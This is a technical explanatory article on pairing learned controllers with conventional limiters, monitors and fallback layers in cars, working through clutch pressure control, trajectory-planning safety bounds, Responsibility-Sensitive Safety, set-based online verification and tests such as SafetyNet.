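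Engineers can also correct for drift without a neural network. Park and Choi estimate the clutch torque from the engine's torque and acceleration. For example, if the engine produces 300 Nm, has a rotational inertia of 0.2 kg m² and is slowing at 180 rad/s², the clutch must be taking 300 + 0.2 × 180 = 336 Nm. Their program compares these estimates with a standard pressure-torque curve, then adjusts the curve's slope for friction and shifts it sideways for wear and hysteresis. They applied it to the engine clutch of a production hybrid. Because the program adjusts only two numbers, engineers can limit both and analyse the result by established methods. A learned correction is worth adding only if it improves on this, probably by handling hysteresis and rapid changes that can't be described with two numbers.

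### Building the pairing

A pairing for clutch control could take the form of residual learning with limits, plus a monitor:

1. A conventional profile specifies the pressure at each moment of the engagement, based on the gear, the engine torque and the oil temperature.
2. A learned component proposes a correction to this pressure.
3. A limiter keeps the correction between −0.5 and +0.5 bar and lets it change by at most 10 bar per second. The total pressure has its own maximum.
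4. A monitor checks that slip is falling as expected and that the clutch isn't too hot.
5. If either check fails, the limiter returns the correction to zero, and the conventional profile controls the rest of the engagement.

In the example clutch, a correction of 0.5 bar changes the torque by at most 0.5 × 67.2 = 33.6 Nm, or 10% of the torque at 5 bar. Over 10 milliseconds, the correction can change the torque by at most 6.7 Nm.

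However, a 10% change in torque can change the engagement time by much more than 10%. Suppose the engine produces 300 Nm, and its side of the clutch has an inertia of 0.2 kg m² and turns 600 revolutions per minute (rpm) faster than the other side. The car is heavy, so the speed on the other side barely changes. At 5 bar, the clutch transmits 336 Nm, and only the 36 Nm above the engine's torque slow the engine. At 4.5 bar, the clutch transmits 302.4 Nm, which leaves just 2.4 Nm to slow it. The plates then slip for 15 times as long, and the friction heat increases accordingly.

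| Effective pressure during slip | Clutch torque | Time to lock-up | Friction heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bar, profile alone | 336 Nm | 0.35 s | 3.7 kJ |
| 5.5 bar | 369.6 Nm | 0.18 s | 2.1 kJ |
| 4.5 bar, no slip check | 302.4 Nm | 5.2 s | 50 kJ |
| 4.5 bar, then 5 bar after a slip check at 0.2 s | 302.4 Nm, then 336 Nm | 0.54 s | 7.1 kJ |

If the plates weigh 2 kilograms and keep all the heat, 50 kilojoules warm them by about 50 °C, compared with 4 °C for the profile alone. Several such engagements in a row could do damage, though a single one might not.

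This is why the pairing needs a slip check as well as a limit. After 0.2 seconds, the remaining slip is 256 rpm with the profile alone and 577 rpm with the worst correction. A monitor that withdraws the correction if slip is still above 400 rpm then reduces the heat from 50 to about 7 kilojoules. The rate limit delays the return to 5 bar by 0.05 seconds, which the table omits because it makes little difference. Corrections down to about −0.2 bar still pass the check, so the network can still make an engagement somewhat gentler.

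The check is simple because cars already measure the speeds it needs. Plate temperature is harder to measure because a sensor in the oil responds more slowly than the plates heat up. The monitor can estimate it from the oil temperature and the friction heat, which it calculates by summing torque times slip speed over time. Assuming the highest plausible friction keeps the estimate cautious.

The torque limit also depends on the friction coefficient μ. If μ is 0.14 instead of 0.12, a correction of 0.5 bar changes the torque by 39.2 Nm instead of 33.6 Nm. Engineers therefore have to calculate the limit from the highest μ they expect, or accept that it is approximate.

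A tight limit also restricts what the network can correct. To bring the torque back to 336 Nm at the higher friction, the network would have to lower the pressure by 0.71 bar, which the limiter doesn't allow. It could fully correct the 0.3 bar error from wear in the earlier example. The limit can stay tight if a conventional method like Park and Choi's corrects slow changes in the profile and the network corrects only the remaining error.

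Bagla and Schneider's latch valve shows another weakness. Near the latch threshold, a slightly higher current can raise the pressure to 17.7 bar, enough for the example clutch to carry more than 1,000 Nm. The limiter would permit the change in the command, but the pressure would rise by far more than 0.5 bar. The pairing therefore needs a separate maximum for the current while the clutch is slipping, with a margin for hysteresis. A pressure sensor would let the monitor check the result directly, but Park and Choi designed their method to work without one, which saves a part.

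Returning to the conventional profile helps only if that profile can handle the situation. If μ falls to 0.10, the clutch can transmit only 280 Nm at 5 bar. The engine produces 300 Nm, so its speed rises and the plates never lock, even with no correction. The conventional controller needs its own way to handle this, such as raising the pressure or reducing the engine's torque.

### Comfort, lost drive and two clutches

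The limits keep the torque close to the conventional value, but they don't guarantee a comfortable gear change. At lock-up, the engine stops slowing down, so the clutch torque drops suddenly to the engine's 300 Nm. The drop is 36 Nm with the profile alone and 69.6 Nm with an extra 0.5 bar, so a correction within the limit can nearly double the jolt.

Badly timed corrections can also build up vibration. With a rate limit of 10 bar per second, a correction can swing from −0.5 to +0.5 bar and back five times per second, which could shake the whole car if the shafts between the engine and the wheels naturally vibrate at about that frequency. A lower rate limit would help, but it would slow down useful corrections.

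Engineers therefore have to test comfort on hardware, with and without the learned part. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a suitable experimental design for a related problem, vibration in a powertrain whose parts have some play between them. It compares no control, model-based control alone, learned control alone and the combination on the same test bench. It also includes five separately trained versions of each learned controller, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run. A similar clutch experiment would show whether the learned correction improves on the conventional profile enough to justify the extra work.

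When something goes wrong, the monitor should usually return to the conventional profile before it tries opening the clutch. Opening the clutch stops the slip and the friction heat, but it also disconnects the engine from the wheels, which is harmless in a car park but not halfway through overtaking a lorry. In a hybrid, the electric motor may be able to keep the car moving. But Park and Choi note that the engine clutch may have to engage because the motor is too weak to start the car on a steep hill. If the monitor opened the clutch there, the car could roll backwards unless the brakes held it. Opening the clutch should therefore be a last resort, used only after engineers have checked its effects in each driving situation.

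A dual-clutch gearbox uses one clutch for the odd gears and the other for the even gears, so it can prepare the next gear before releasing the current one. But a pressure that is safe for either clutch alone can be dangerous when applied to both at once.

Suppose the engine turns ten times for each turn of the wheels in second gear and seven times in third. With the driver pressing the accelerator lightly, the engine produces 50 Nm, so the wheels receive 500 Nm in second gear. If both clutches have an effective pressure of 5 bar, the second-gear clutch stays locked while the third-gear clutch slips and takes 336 Nm from the engine's shaft. The engine supplies only 50 Nm, so the other 286 Nm must come from the wheels, through second gear. The wheels receive 7 × 336 = 2,352 Nm through third gear but lose 10 × 286 = 2,860 Nm through second, so they are braked by 508 Nm while the driver is still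 pressing the accelerator.

A monitor that checked each clutch separately would allow this, because 5 bar is a normal pressure for both. The monitor needs a rule for the two pressures together. In this example, the car starts to brake if the third-gear clutch exceeds about 2.5 bar while the second-gear clutch is locked. At 0.74 bar, the third-gear clutch already carries the engine's full 50 Nm, so the second-gear clutch should be releasing by then. The rule still compares a few known quantities, though it also depends on a good estimate of the engine's torque.

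Limiting the network's corrections makes the conflict much smaller. Suppose the conventional profile has just completed the change to third gear, with 0.74 bar on the new clutch and no effective pressure on the old one. If the network adds 0.5 bar to both, the torque at the wheels falls from 350 to about 249 Nm. The driver would probably feel this, but the car would not brake. The joint rule matters most for a network that sets both pressures freely, because such a network could cause the full conflict. The conventional profile also needs the rule in case of a programming error.

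### Comparison with other uses of AI in cars

The BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, worked with the car-parts supplier ZF on methods for auditing AI in vehicles. The project's final results, BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), cover only selected parts of this field. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project chose a use case for its first practical tests by comparing ten candidates, all concerned with driving or driver assistance. Clutch control was not among the ten, although ZF makes automatic gearboxes.

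They rated each use case for its importance to safety, its complexity, how easily someone could attack it, the resources it needs and how far its results would apply elsewhere. Complexity means the effort needed to work out the remaining risk. They rated collision avoidance, lane changing, road user detection and behaviour prediction as complex, and lane keeping and adaptive cruise control as medium. They rated only a traffic sign assistant and global path planning as simple. Global path planning means choosing a route to the destination, not the car's exact path through traffic, and they considered it irrelevant to safety.

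By the same standard, clutch control probably counts as simple, since a few pressures, speeds and temperatures describe most of what matters. It also needs no camera, so an attacker can't mislead it with a sticker on a road sign. Fraunhofer HHI's *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2021) supports the general argument, stating that restricting an AI system's task and complexity may make the system easier to audit, and that a redundant method without AI can serve as a sanity check.

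A network can be unreliable even on a simple task. Alagarswamy and colleagues trained a standard image classifier for a traffic sign assistant. Their example requirement was more than 90% accuracy in heavy rain. The classifier reached about 79% in simulated rain and about 21% under a digital attack. The assistant only displays signs to the driver, so an error has limited consequences, but no simple formula can tell from the image whether the answer is right. A clutch controller's corrections might be wrong just as often, but a limiter can keep them within half a bar.

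## Why is a conventional safety bound so hard to write for trajectory planning?

A safety bound for trajectory planning is hard to write because a path's safety depends on what other road users do next. A bound that allows for everything they could do leaves the car almost nowhere to drive. Engineers can prove that the car won't cause a collision if they assume that other road users stay within certain limits, but they have no comparable way to prove that a manoeuvre is sensible.

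### One scene, several good paths

A trajectory planner chooses a car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It typically outputs a series of points, each with a position, speed and direction, and replaces the series several times per second.

For the clutch, a conventional profile already gave an acceptable pressure, so a limiter could keep the network's output within half a bar of it. The same approach doesn't work for a car's path, because a path closer to the conventional one isn't necessarily safer. Suppose a van has broken down in the middle lane of a three-lane road with lanes 3.5 metres wide. A car approaching from behind can pass on the left, pass on the right or stop. If a conventional planner chooses the left lane and a learned planner chooses the right, their paths are 7 metres apart and both are safe. The path halfway between them would hit the van, even though it is only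 3.5 metres from the conventional one.

Distance from a reference path is therefore a poor measure of safety. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of several scores in a supervisor for planners. The score is the sum of the squared sideways distances between the planned points and the reference path, and lower is better. If the reference is the centre of the middle lane, a path with 20 points in the next lane scores 20 × 3.5² = 245, while a path that hits the van half a metre off centre scores 20 × 0.5² = 5. Moller and colleagues plan to add a score for nearby obstacles, but the current version has none, and its processor is too limited for a full collision check.

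The supervisor's other checks are more like the clutch limits. They test whether the path requires more acceleration or a tighter turn than the car can manage, and whether the planner delivered it on time. Evaluating a path takes about 1.1 milliseconds on an embedded processor. These checks reject paths the car can't follow, but they don't detect whether a path it can follow would hit a van.

### What other road users could do next

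Unlike the wall in the earlier robot example, other vehicles move, and the range of places they could reach grows quickly over time. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and may brake or accelerate at 8 m/s².

| Time from now | Distance if it brakes | Distance at constant speed | Distance if it accelerates | Length of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 11 m | 15 m | 19 m | 8 m |
| 2 s | 14 m | 30 m | 46 m | 32 m |
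| 3 s | 14 m | 45 m | 81 m | 67 m |

After 3 seconds, the car can be anywhere from 14 to 81 metres ahead of its current position. A monitor that must account for every possible position has to treat the whole 67-metre range as occupied.

Steering makes the problem worse. A car that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² moves 2 metres sideways in one second, enough to cross into the oncoming lane. Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 15 m/s, are 30 metres apart one second before they pass, and by then neither can stop in time. A monitor that allowed for such a swerve would have to reject every meeting of two cars on an ordinary road. According to the 2022 review *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, a monitor that treats all other vehicles in dense traffic as trying to hit the car would probably predict a collision every few seconds.

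*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway. Nothing the car does can guarantee that it won't be hit, and it can avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. In the strict sense used for the robot, a car in traffic is hardly ever in its recoverable set. Engineers have to assume something about other drivers before they can calculate a useful recoverable set.

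Designers can't simply take their assumption about other drivers' behavior from recordings, because those drivers also respond to the car itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may predict one planner's accident rate correctly and still be wrong about the next planner's. If the new planner occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not include their reaction.

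### Rules that need judgement

Traffic law narrows down what other road users should do, but it was written for human readers. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) notes that driving rules have exceptions, conflict in some contexts and often leave room for interpretation. One of its examples is Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells overtaking drivers to move back to the left as soon as they can, but not to "cut in".

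A program needs a number for the gap a car must leave before moving back in after overtaking. If the car is 5 m/s faster than the one it has overtaken, each extra 10 metres of gap keeps it in the overtaking lane for another 2 seconds. A 10-metre gap may frighten the driver behind, while a 40-metre gap takes 8 seconds to open and may hold up faster traffic. The best choice depends on speed, weather and who else is on the road. Drivers are also supposed not to pull out if this would make someone else slow down, but a car that always followed this rule might never leave a side street in dense traffic.

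A driver should also sometimes break a traffic rule. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, objects that a car restricted to legal paths would do the wrong thing if a harmless infraction could prevent a fatal pile-up. To allow exceptions in emergencies, engineers would have to define what counts as an emergency.

### No fallback that always works

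Whether a car can stop safely depends on where it stops and how suddenly, even though stopping is the obvious safe state. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University gives UK motorways as an example of a place where a stationary car isn't safe. A car that stops in the middle of a junction may also block crossing traffic.

Even braking can cause a crash. Suppose a false alarm makes a car brake at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, with another car following 30 metres behind at the same speed. Moller and colleagues cite human reaction times of 0.7 to 1.5 seconds. If both cars brake equally hard, a following driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds stops in time, but one who takes 1.5 seconds hits the car in front at a relative speed of 12 m/s.

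In other cases it is too late to brake and only swerving helps. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes a track test in which a simulated vehicle cut in front of the test car. To avoid a collision, the car could wait a quarter of a second longer if it swerved onto the shoulder than if it braked. But swerving requires a free lane, so the backup controller has to choose a manoeuvre to suit the scene.

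If the fallback brakes gently, the monitor must predict other traffic further ahead. From 15 m/s, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 1.9 seconds, and one braking at 4 m/s² stops in 3.75 seconds. During that time, the range of positions for the other car in the table grows to 28 metres and 98 metres respectively. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this trade-off and uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. Harder braking would be less comfortable, and softer braking would make the monitor reject more paths.

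### Monitors that forbid ordinary driving

One condition for a reliable pairing is that the monitor rarely intervenes. A monitor that approves only trajectories that are certain to be safe fails this condition in everyday situations. Suppose a car needs 3 seconds to turn across the oncoming lane, where cars approach at 15 m/s with 60 metres between them. If they keep their speed, each gap lasts 4 seconds, so a human driver can turn. A monitor that allows for the oncoming cars accelerating at 8 m/s² requires a gap of 81 metres, so the car waits until the traffic thins out.

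Pedestrians cause a similar problem. Imagine someone standing a metre from the car's lane who could step out at 2 m/s and reach the lane in half a second. The car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The worst moment for the pedestrian to step out is when the car is half a second away, because any later and the front of the car will already have passed. At a speed of v, the car must therefore be able to stop within 0.5v metres:

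0.3v + v²/16 ≤ 0.5v.

This gives v ≤ 3.2 m/s, or about 12 km/h. On a busy shopping street, the car would have to pass everyone near the kerb at a jogging pace.

### Monitors that turn into planners

Engineers can reduce these false alarms by giving the monitor more information. It could use a map to determine right of way, work out which lanes are free, and predict which pedestrians are about to cross. Each addition makes the monitor more like the planner it is supposed to check, and harder to verify.

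*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) keeps the check simple by requiring each component that proposes a manoeuvre to propose an escape path as well. The monitor only tests whether that path overlaps with anywhere other road users could be in the worst case. But somebody still has to write one program that finds escape paths and another that predicts where other road users could be.

According to *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues on a 2024 seminar of industry and research experts, engineers are unlikely to be able to design rule-based monitors for some learned components, and monitors may restrict a system too much. Participants also found no settled way to decide which is right when the monitor and the learned component disagree. They thought that protecting learned components with classical ones increases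 confidence but gives up much of the benefit of learning, the ability to handle new situations. The outlook in the report is better for planning than for perception, because researchers have already formally verified some decision-making and path-planning components.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, answer most of these objections by changing the goal from never being involved in an accident to never causing one. Their approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is based on the duty of care, a legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver has to allow for reasonable mistakes by other people, but not for everything they could physically do.

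RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The first rule leads to a minimum following distance:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at no more than a. It then brakes at no less than b, while the front car brakes at no more than c. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

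The first three terms match those in the formula for the robot and the wall, with the response time in place of the check interval. They give the distance the rear car covers before it stops. Unlike the wall, the front car keeps moving while it brakes, so the last term subtracts its braking distance.

Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 = 135.4 metres and the front car 56.3 metres, so the minimum distance is about 79 metres.

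If the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction over time. A collision can only happen after the distance becomes unsafe, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room for this response. It therefore either restores a safe distance or stops without touching the car in front, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe.

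The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so the rule can also limit a learned planner. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the rules for motion along the road in a theorem prover, proved that no collision occurs in the model, and transferred the proof to executable code.

RSS also keeps the monitor simple. For each nearby car, the monitor calculates the highest acceleration the rules allow, then uses the lowest of these limits. If three cars lead to limits of +2, +1 and −4 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s². This works because each rule only sets an upper limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a small change to the rules could stop this working. For example, if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, this could conflict with braking for the car in front, and the monitor would have to consider all the cars together.

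How useful the rule is depends on its parameters. The table changes one at a time in the example above.

| Assumption | Minimum distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 79 m |
| Own car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 39 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 90 m |
| Response takes 1.5 s instead of 0.5 | 127 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 135 m |

A lane of 5-metre cars carries about 1,300 cars per hour with 79-metre gaps and about 2,450 with 39-metre gaps. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to assume strong brakes, which permit the shorter gap, but the assumption may be false on a wet road. If the front car in the original example brakes at 10 m/s² when the formula allows for only 8, the rear car can hit it at about 9.5 m/s.

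Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what drivers may expect of each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving is a social one. For example, the RSS rule for cars driving towards each other requires the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. Society has to decide whether such a rule is fair, because engineers can only prove what follows from it.

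### Set-based verification and fail-safe trajectories

A second approach keeps more of the original prediction problem. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for what they call legal safety, meaning the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. There are too many traffic situations to verify in advance, so the monitor checks each path while the car is driving.

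The monitor calculates the set of all places each road user could legally occupy at each moment. Traffic rules make these sets much smaller. If the speed limit is 15 m/s, the car in the earlier table can travel at most 45 metres in 3 seconds instead of 81, so a gap of 60 metres is again long enough for the left turn.

The planner, which may be learned, proposes a comfortable path based on what other people will most likely do. The monitor then works in four steps:

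1. It finds the last moment on this path at which the car could still escape from every legal development of the scene.
2. It plans a fail-safe trajectory from that moment, which avoids all the places other road users could legally occupy.
3. It checks that this trajectory ends in a state the car can safely remain in, such as standing still before a junction.
4. If all this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed path up to that moment. Otherwise, it continues with the last verified plan, including its fail-safe trajectory.

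The car always has a verified plan available, as in Black-Box Simplex. This also makes the monitor less cautious than its predictions suggest, because the car can start on a path that may be unsafe if another road user behaves unexpectedly, as long as there is a way out. In one of Pek's examples, a car begins to change lanes although a faster vehicle could legally close the gap. The car's fail-safe trajectory leads back into the original lane. The gap is still large enough at the next planning cycle, 0.6 seconds later, so the car completes the manoeuvre without using that trajectory.

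In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff report 127 experiments with a BMW on a closed track, at up to 15 m/s. They used foam dummies as obstacles and simulated the moving traffic. In some runs, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The car remained safe in every experiment, and verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three cases they describe in detail. This is good evidence that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories, including evasive manoeuvres with sideways acceleration of up to 4.8 m/s², but weaker evidence about traffic, because no other drivers were present to react.

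Pek therefore also tested the monitor on three scenes recorded around Munich: a left turn, a lane change and a pedestrian stepping into the road. In the left-turn and pedestrian scenes, he combined it with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users. Even with that planner, the simulated car avoided every collision. It approached the junction too fast, braked at up to 6 m/s² and stopped for less than 2 seconds before turning. In the pedestrian scene, the monitor had to intervene repeatedly, but the car's average speed was 6.36 m/s, slightly higher than the 6.09 m/s with an ordinary planner.

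To find out how often the monitor would intervene in everyday traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route during the afternoon rush. They made four trips and analysed the one with the most interventions. The monitor made 6,157 checks and failed to verify the driver's actions in 101 of them, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff then examined each case by hand. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of checks:

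| Reason for the intervention | Checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Monitor did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Software failed to find an existing fail-safe trajectory | 14 | No |
| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

More than half of the interventions were therefore false alarms. They make up only 0.87% of all checks, or roughly 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive, and the longest would have slowed the car by about 30%, which a passenger might accept. However, most of the false alarms happened because the monitor included too few traffic rules, and others because its planning software failed. Adding right-of-way rules would prevent many of the rule-related false alarms but make the monitor more complicated.

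Set-based verification can also check learned planners. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to a car in which a large language model chooses the manoeuvres. Its guarantee, too, covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules and models.

### Perception, law-abiding traffic and blame

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) points out that both replies exclude behaviour for which only another road user would be to blame. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because other people may not follow its common-sense rules, and because it has no formal specification for checking paths while the car is driving. Their own guarantee is more precise about which behaviour it covers, but it also depends on people obeying the rules.

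Both methods' proofs also depend on locating other road users, so a perception fault can invalidate either one. RSS calculates no safe distance to a car that the sensors miss, and set-based verification can include measurement errors only if their maximum size is known.

The pedestrian scene shows how much the assumption about lawful behaviour matters. A man was walking along the pavement looking at his phone, and then crossed the road. The rules in Pek's model don't allow pedestrians to cross in front of passing vehicles, so the monitor would normally have excluded this possibility. Pek removed the restriction for this man, and the car slowed down in time. He suggests that an additional prediction module could make such decisions. But engineers typically use learning for tasks like recognising a distracted pedestrian, so the safety of the conventional monitor would partly depend on another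 learned component. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield doubts that a car's sensors can even detect whether someone is looking at a phone.

Removing the restriction for everyone would avoid this dependence, but the vehicle would then have to pass many pedestrians at a jogging pace. Pek and Althoff's predictions also adapt when a road user visibly breaks a rule. This helps with a driver who is already speeding, but less with someone who steps off the kerb without warning.

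Critics disagree with the developers about how cautious the method is. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London expects low speeds and stop-and-go driving. John McDermid of the University of York notes that in one published example the car would follow a fail-safe trajectory more than half the time, which could make it a nuisance and possibly a danger to others. In a press release from his university in Munich (TUM, 2020), Althoff says simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

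The recorded drive supports Althoff more than his critics, because it covers ordinary traffic instead of a few seconds chosen for their difficulty. But the human driver had right of way on most of the route, and the monitor never controlled the car. If it had braked, the traffic behind would have reacted and later situations would have been different, so only driving with the monitor switched on can settle the question.

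Blame is easier to assign. If a collision happens despite a correct proof and accurate sensor data, Pek and Althoff can argue that someone else broke the rules. That argument is valuable to a manufacturer in court, but McDermid expects people not to accept a car that keeps to its path just because the accident would be someone else's fault. RSS requires more, since its fifth rule says a car must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. In either case, the number of remaining injuries depends on how often people break the assumed rules, which no proof can establish.

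### Which part of planning can be bounded

A conventional monitor can answer some questions about a learned path much more reliably than others.

| Question about the path | Can a conventional monitor answer it? |
|---|---|
| Can the car physically follow it? | Yes, from the limits of its tyres, steering and brakes |
| Will it hit a stationary object? | Yes, if the sensors detect the object |
| Could it cause a collision with someone who obeys the rules? | Yes, if the monitor's rules and motion limits are correct |
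| Could someone who breaks the rules hit the car? | Only for violations the engineers included |
| Is the manoeuvre sensible? | No, because nobody can fully write down what this means |

Engineers can therefore bound collisions under stated assumptions, even for a planner that ignores all other traffic.

But that planner still drove badly. It approached the junction too fast and relied on hard braking, which a monitor that only checks for collisions would not flag. Such a monitor would also accept a car that waits behind the broken-down van until someone tows it away, or that changes lanes ten times without making progress. Engineers could add a rule against each of these behaviors, but waiting is right if the other lanes are full, and changing lanes repeatedly may be right on the approach to a complicated junction.

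The learned planner is useful mainly because it can make such choices without a complete set of rules. Staying close to the conventional profile limited both danger and poor performance for the clutch. In planning, the monitor can limit one kind of danger, but the quality of the driving still depends on the learned component.

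## How have learned planners with conventional checkers performed in tests and on the road?

In the best-documented test of a learned planner with a conventional checker, the checker prevented 95% of the planner's collisions in simulation, but the car fell behind human drivers more often. NVIDIA and Waymo describe related designs for cars on public roads. Companies seldom publish how often their checkers reject a path, so outsiders can't tell how much of a car's safety comes from the checker.

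### SafetyNet

In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Level 5, the self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, paired a learned planner with a rule-based fallback layer and tested a car using both in San Francisco. The planner learned to imitate 300 hours of human driving. It receives the positions of other road users, a detailed map, the traffic lights and the route. A neural network calculates how sharply the car should turn and how its acceleration should change at each moment. A fixed formula converts these values into a path, limiting them to what the car can physically achieve.

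The fallback layer then puts the path through three groups of tests:

- Physical limits: acceleration, curvature and their rates of change must stay within bounds that come from vehicle tests. The engineers usually set some of these bounds tighter, for comfort.
- Traffic rules: the path must not run a red light or a stop sign, ignore someone's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- Collisions: the path must not overlap with the predicted positions of other road users, and it must keep a minimum distance and time gap.

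If the path passes, the car follows it. Otherwise, the layer generates simple alternative paths along the lane that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It runs the same tests on these and picks the passing path closest to the planner's. Closeness was a poor measure of safety in the example of the broken-down van, but here the layer uses it only to choose among paths that have already passed the safety tests.

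Vitelli and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, with and without the fallback layer, on 80 hours of recorded city driving that they had kept out of the training data.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Falling behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

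The last row counts cases in which the car was behind the recorded human driver's position and more than 5 m/s slower. The fallback layer therefore reduced progress but improved comfort. Part of the improvement in comfort was predictable, because the layer rejects paths with abrupt changes in acceleration and the table counts abrupt braking. Vitelli and colleagues consider the slower driving a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions, though they also suggest making the layer less conservative.

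The planner alone had a collision every 11 miles, and the pairing had one every 217 miles. Both rates would be unacceptable on a real road, but the simulation counted any approach within 5 centimetres of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road as a collision. The traffic was also only partly realistic, because other vehicles could brake or accelerate to avoid the car but always kept to their recorded paths. A real driver might swerve to avoid a collision that the simulation would count, or fail to brake when the simulated driver did. The comparison between the two rates is more reliable than either rate alone, because both planners faced the same traffic model.

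More training data made the planner a better imitator but did not make it safe. Its predicted position four seconds ahead was off by an average of 2.52 metres after training on 5 hours of data and 1.18 metres after 300 hours, but collisions fell much more slowly. Adding the fallback layer kept collisions close to zero, even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of data. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that developers can safely test immature planners this way.

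If collisions hardly depend on the planner's quality, as that result suggests, the fallback layer provides most of the safety, and the learned planner is worth adding only if it drives more smoothly or makes better progress than a conventional planner. Vitelli and colleagues argue that conventional planners need too much hand-tuning to reach human performance, but their experiments compare the pairing only with the learned planner on its own. They could have measured the benefit of learning by also running the fallback layer with just its own simple paths.

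The planner cut corners too closely, treated long vehicles such as buses as if they were the size of cars, and sometimes failed to yield to oncoming vehicles at traffic lights. The researchers trace the failures to yield to artificial disturbances they had added during training. The fallback layer caught these mistakes but missed others because it set no minimum distance to the edge of the lane and didn't fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers. In one simulated scene, an accepted path took the car close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and no fallback path left a comfortable gap.

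On the road, the pairing drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. It merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, but this figure doesn't separate false alarms from justified interventions. The test was also too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, which would mean only about 0.7 collisions in 150 miles.

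### A left turn with two controllers

Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, ran a learned controller in parallel with a rule-based safety controller, which they also involved in training. Their simulated car turns left across the path of one oncoming car, which has right of way and never yields. The learned controller is a neural network that sets the accelerator based on both cars' positions and speeds. A conventional controller steers, and the safety controller can only brake.

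A switching rule calculates when each car will reach the point where their paths cross. Suppose the turning car is 20 metres from that point at 5 m/s, and the oncoming car is 36 metres away at 12 m/s. The turning car would arrive in 4 seconds and the oncoming car in 3. If the rule requires a difference of at least 2 seconds, the turning car has to yield. The network stays in control until the last place from which the car can stop before the crossing point. At 5 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², that is 2.5 metres before where it must stop. The safety controller then overrides the network and brakes.

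During training, the network received rewards for speed, comfort and staying in the lane, and lost 25 points at every step in which the Safety controller was active. Aksjonov and Kyrki show three runs with the trained network. It turned in front of the oncoming car when there was time, slowed down to let it pass when there wasn't, and stopped briefly in the third run. The Safety controller never had to brake. But when the network turned first, it drove well below the 25 km/h speed limit, because the penalties for hard acceleration and for activating the Safety controller outweighed the reward for speed.

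A second network, trained without the 25-point penalty for comparison, also learned to drive smoothly. But it didn't slow down enough for the oncoming car, so the Safety controller had to stop it abruptly, which kept the car safe but wasted energy. Corrections without penalties had a similar effect in *Neural Simplex Architecture*.

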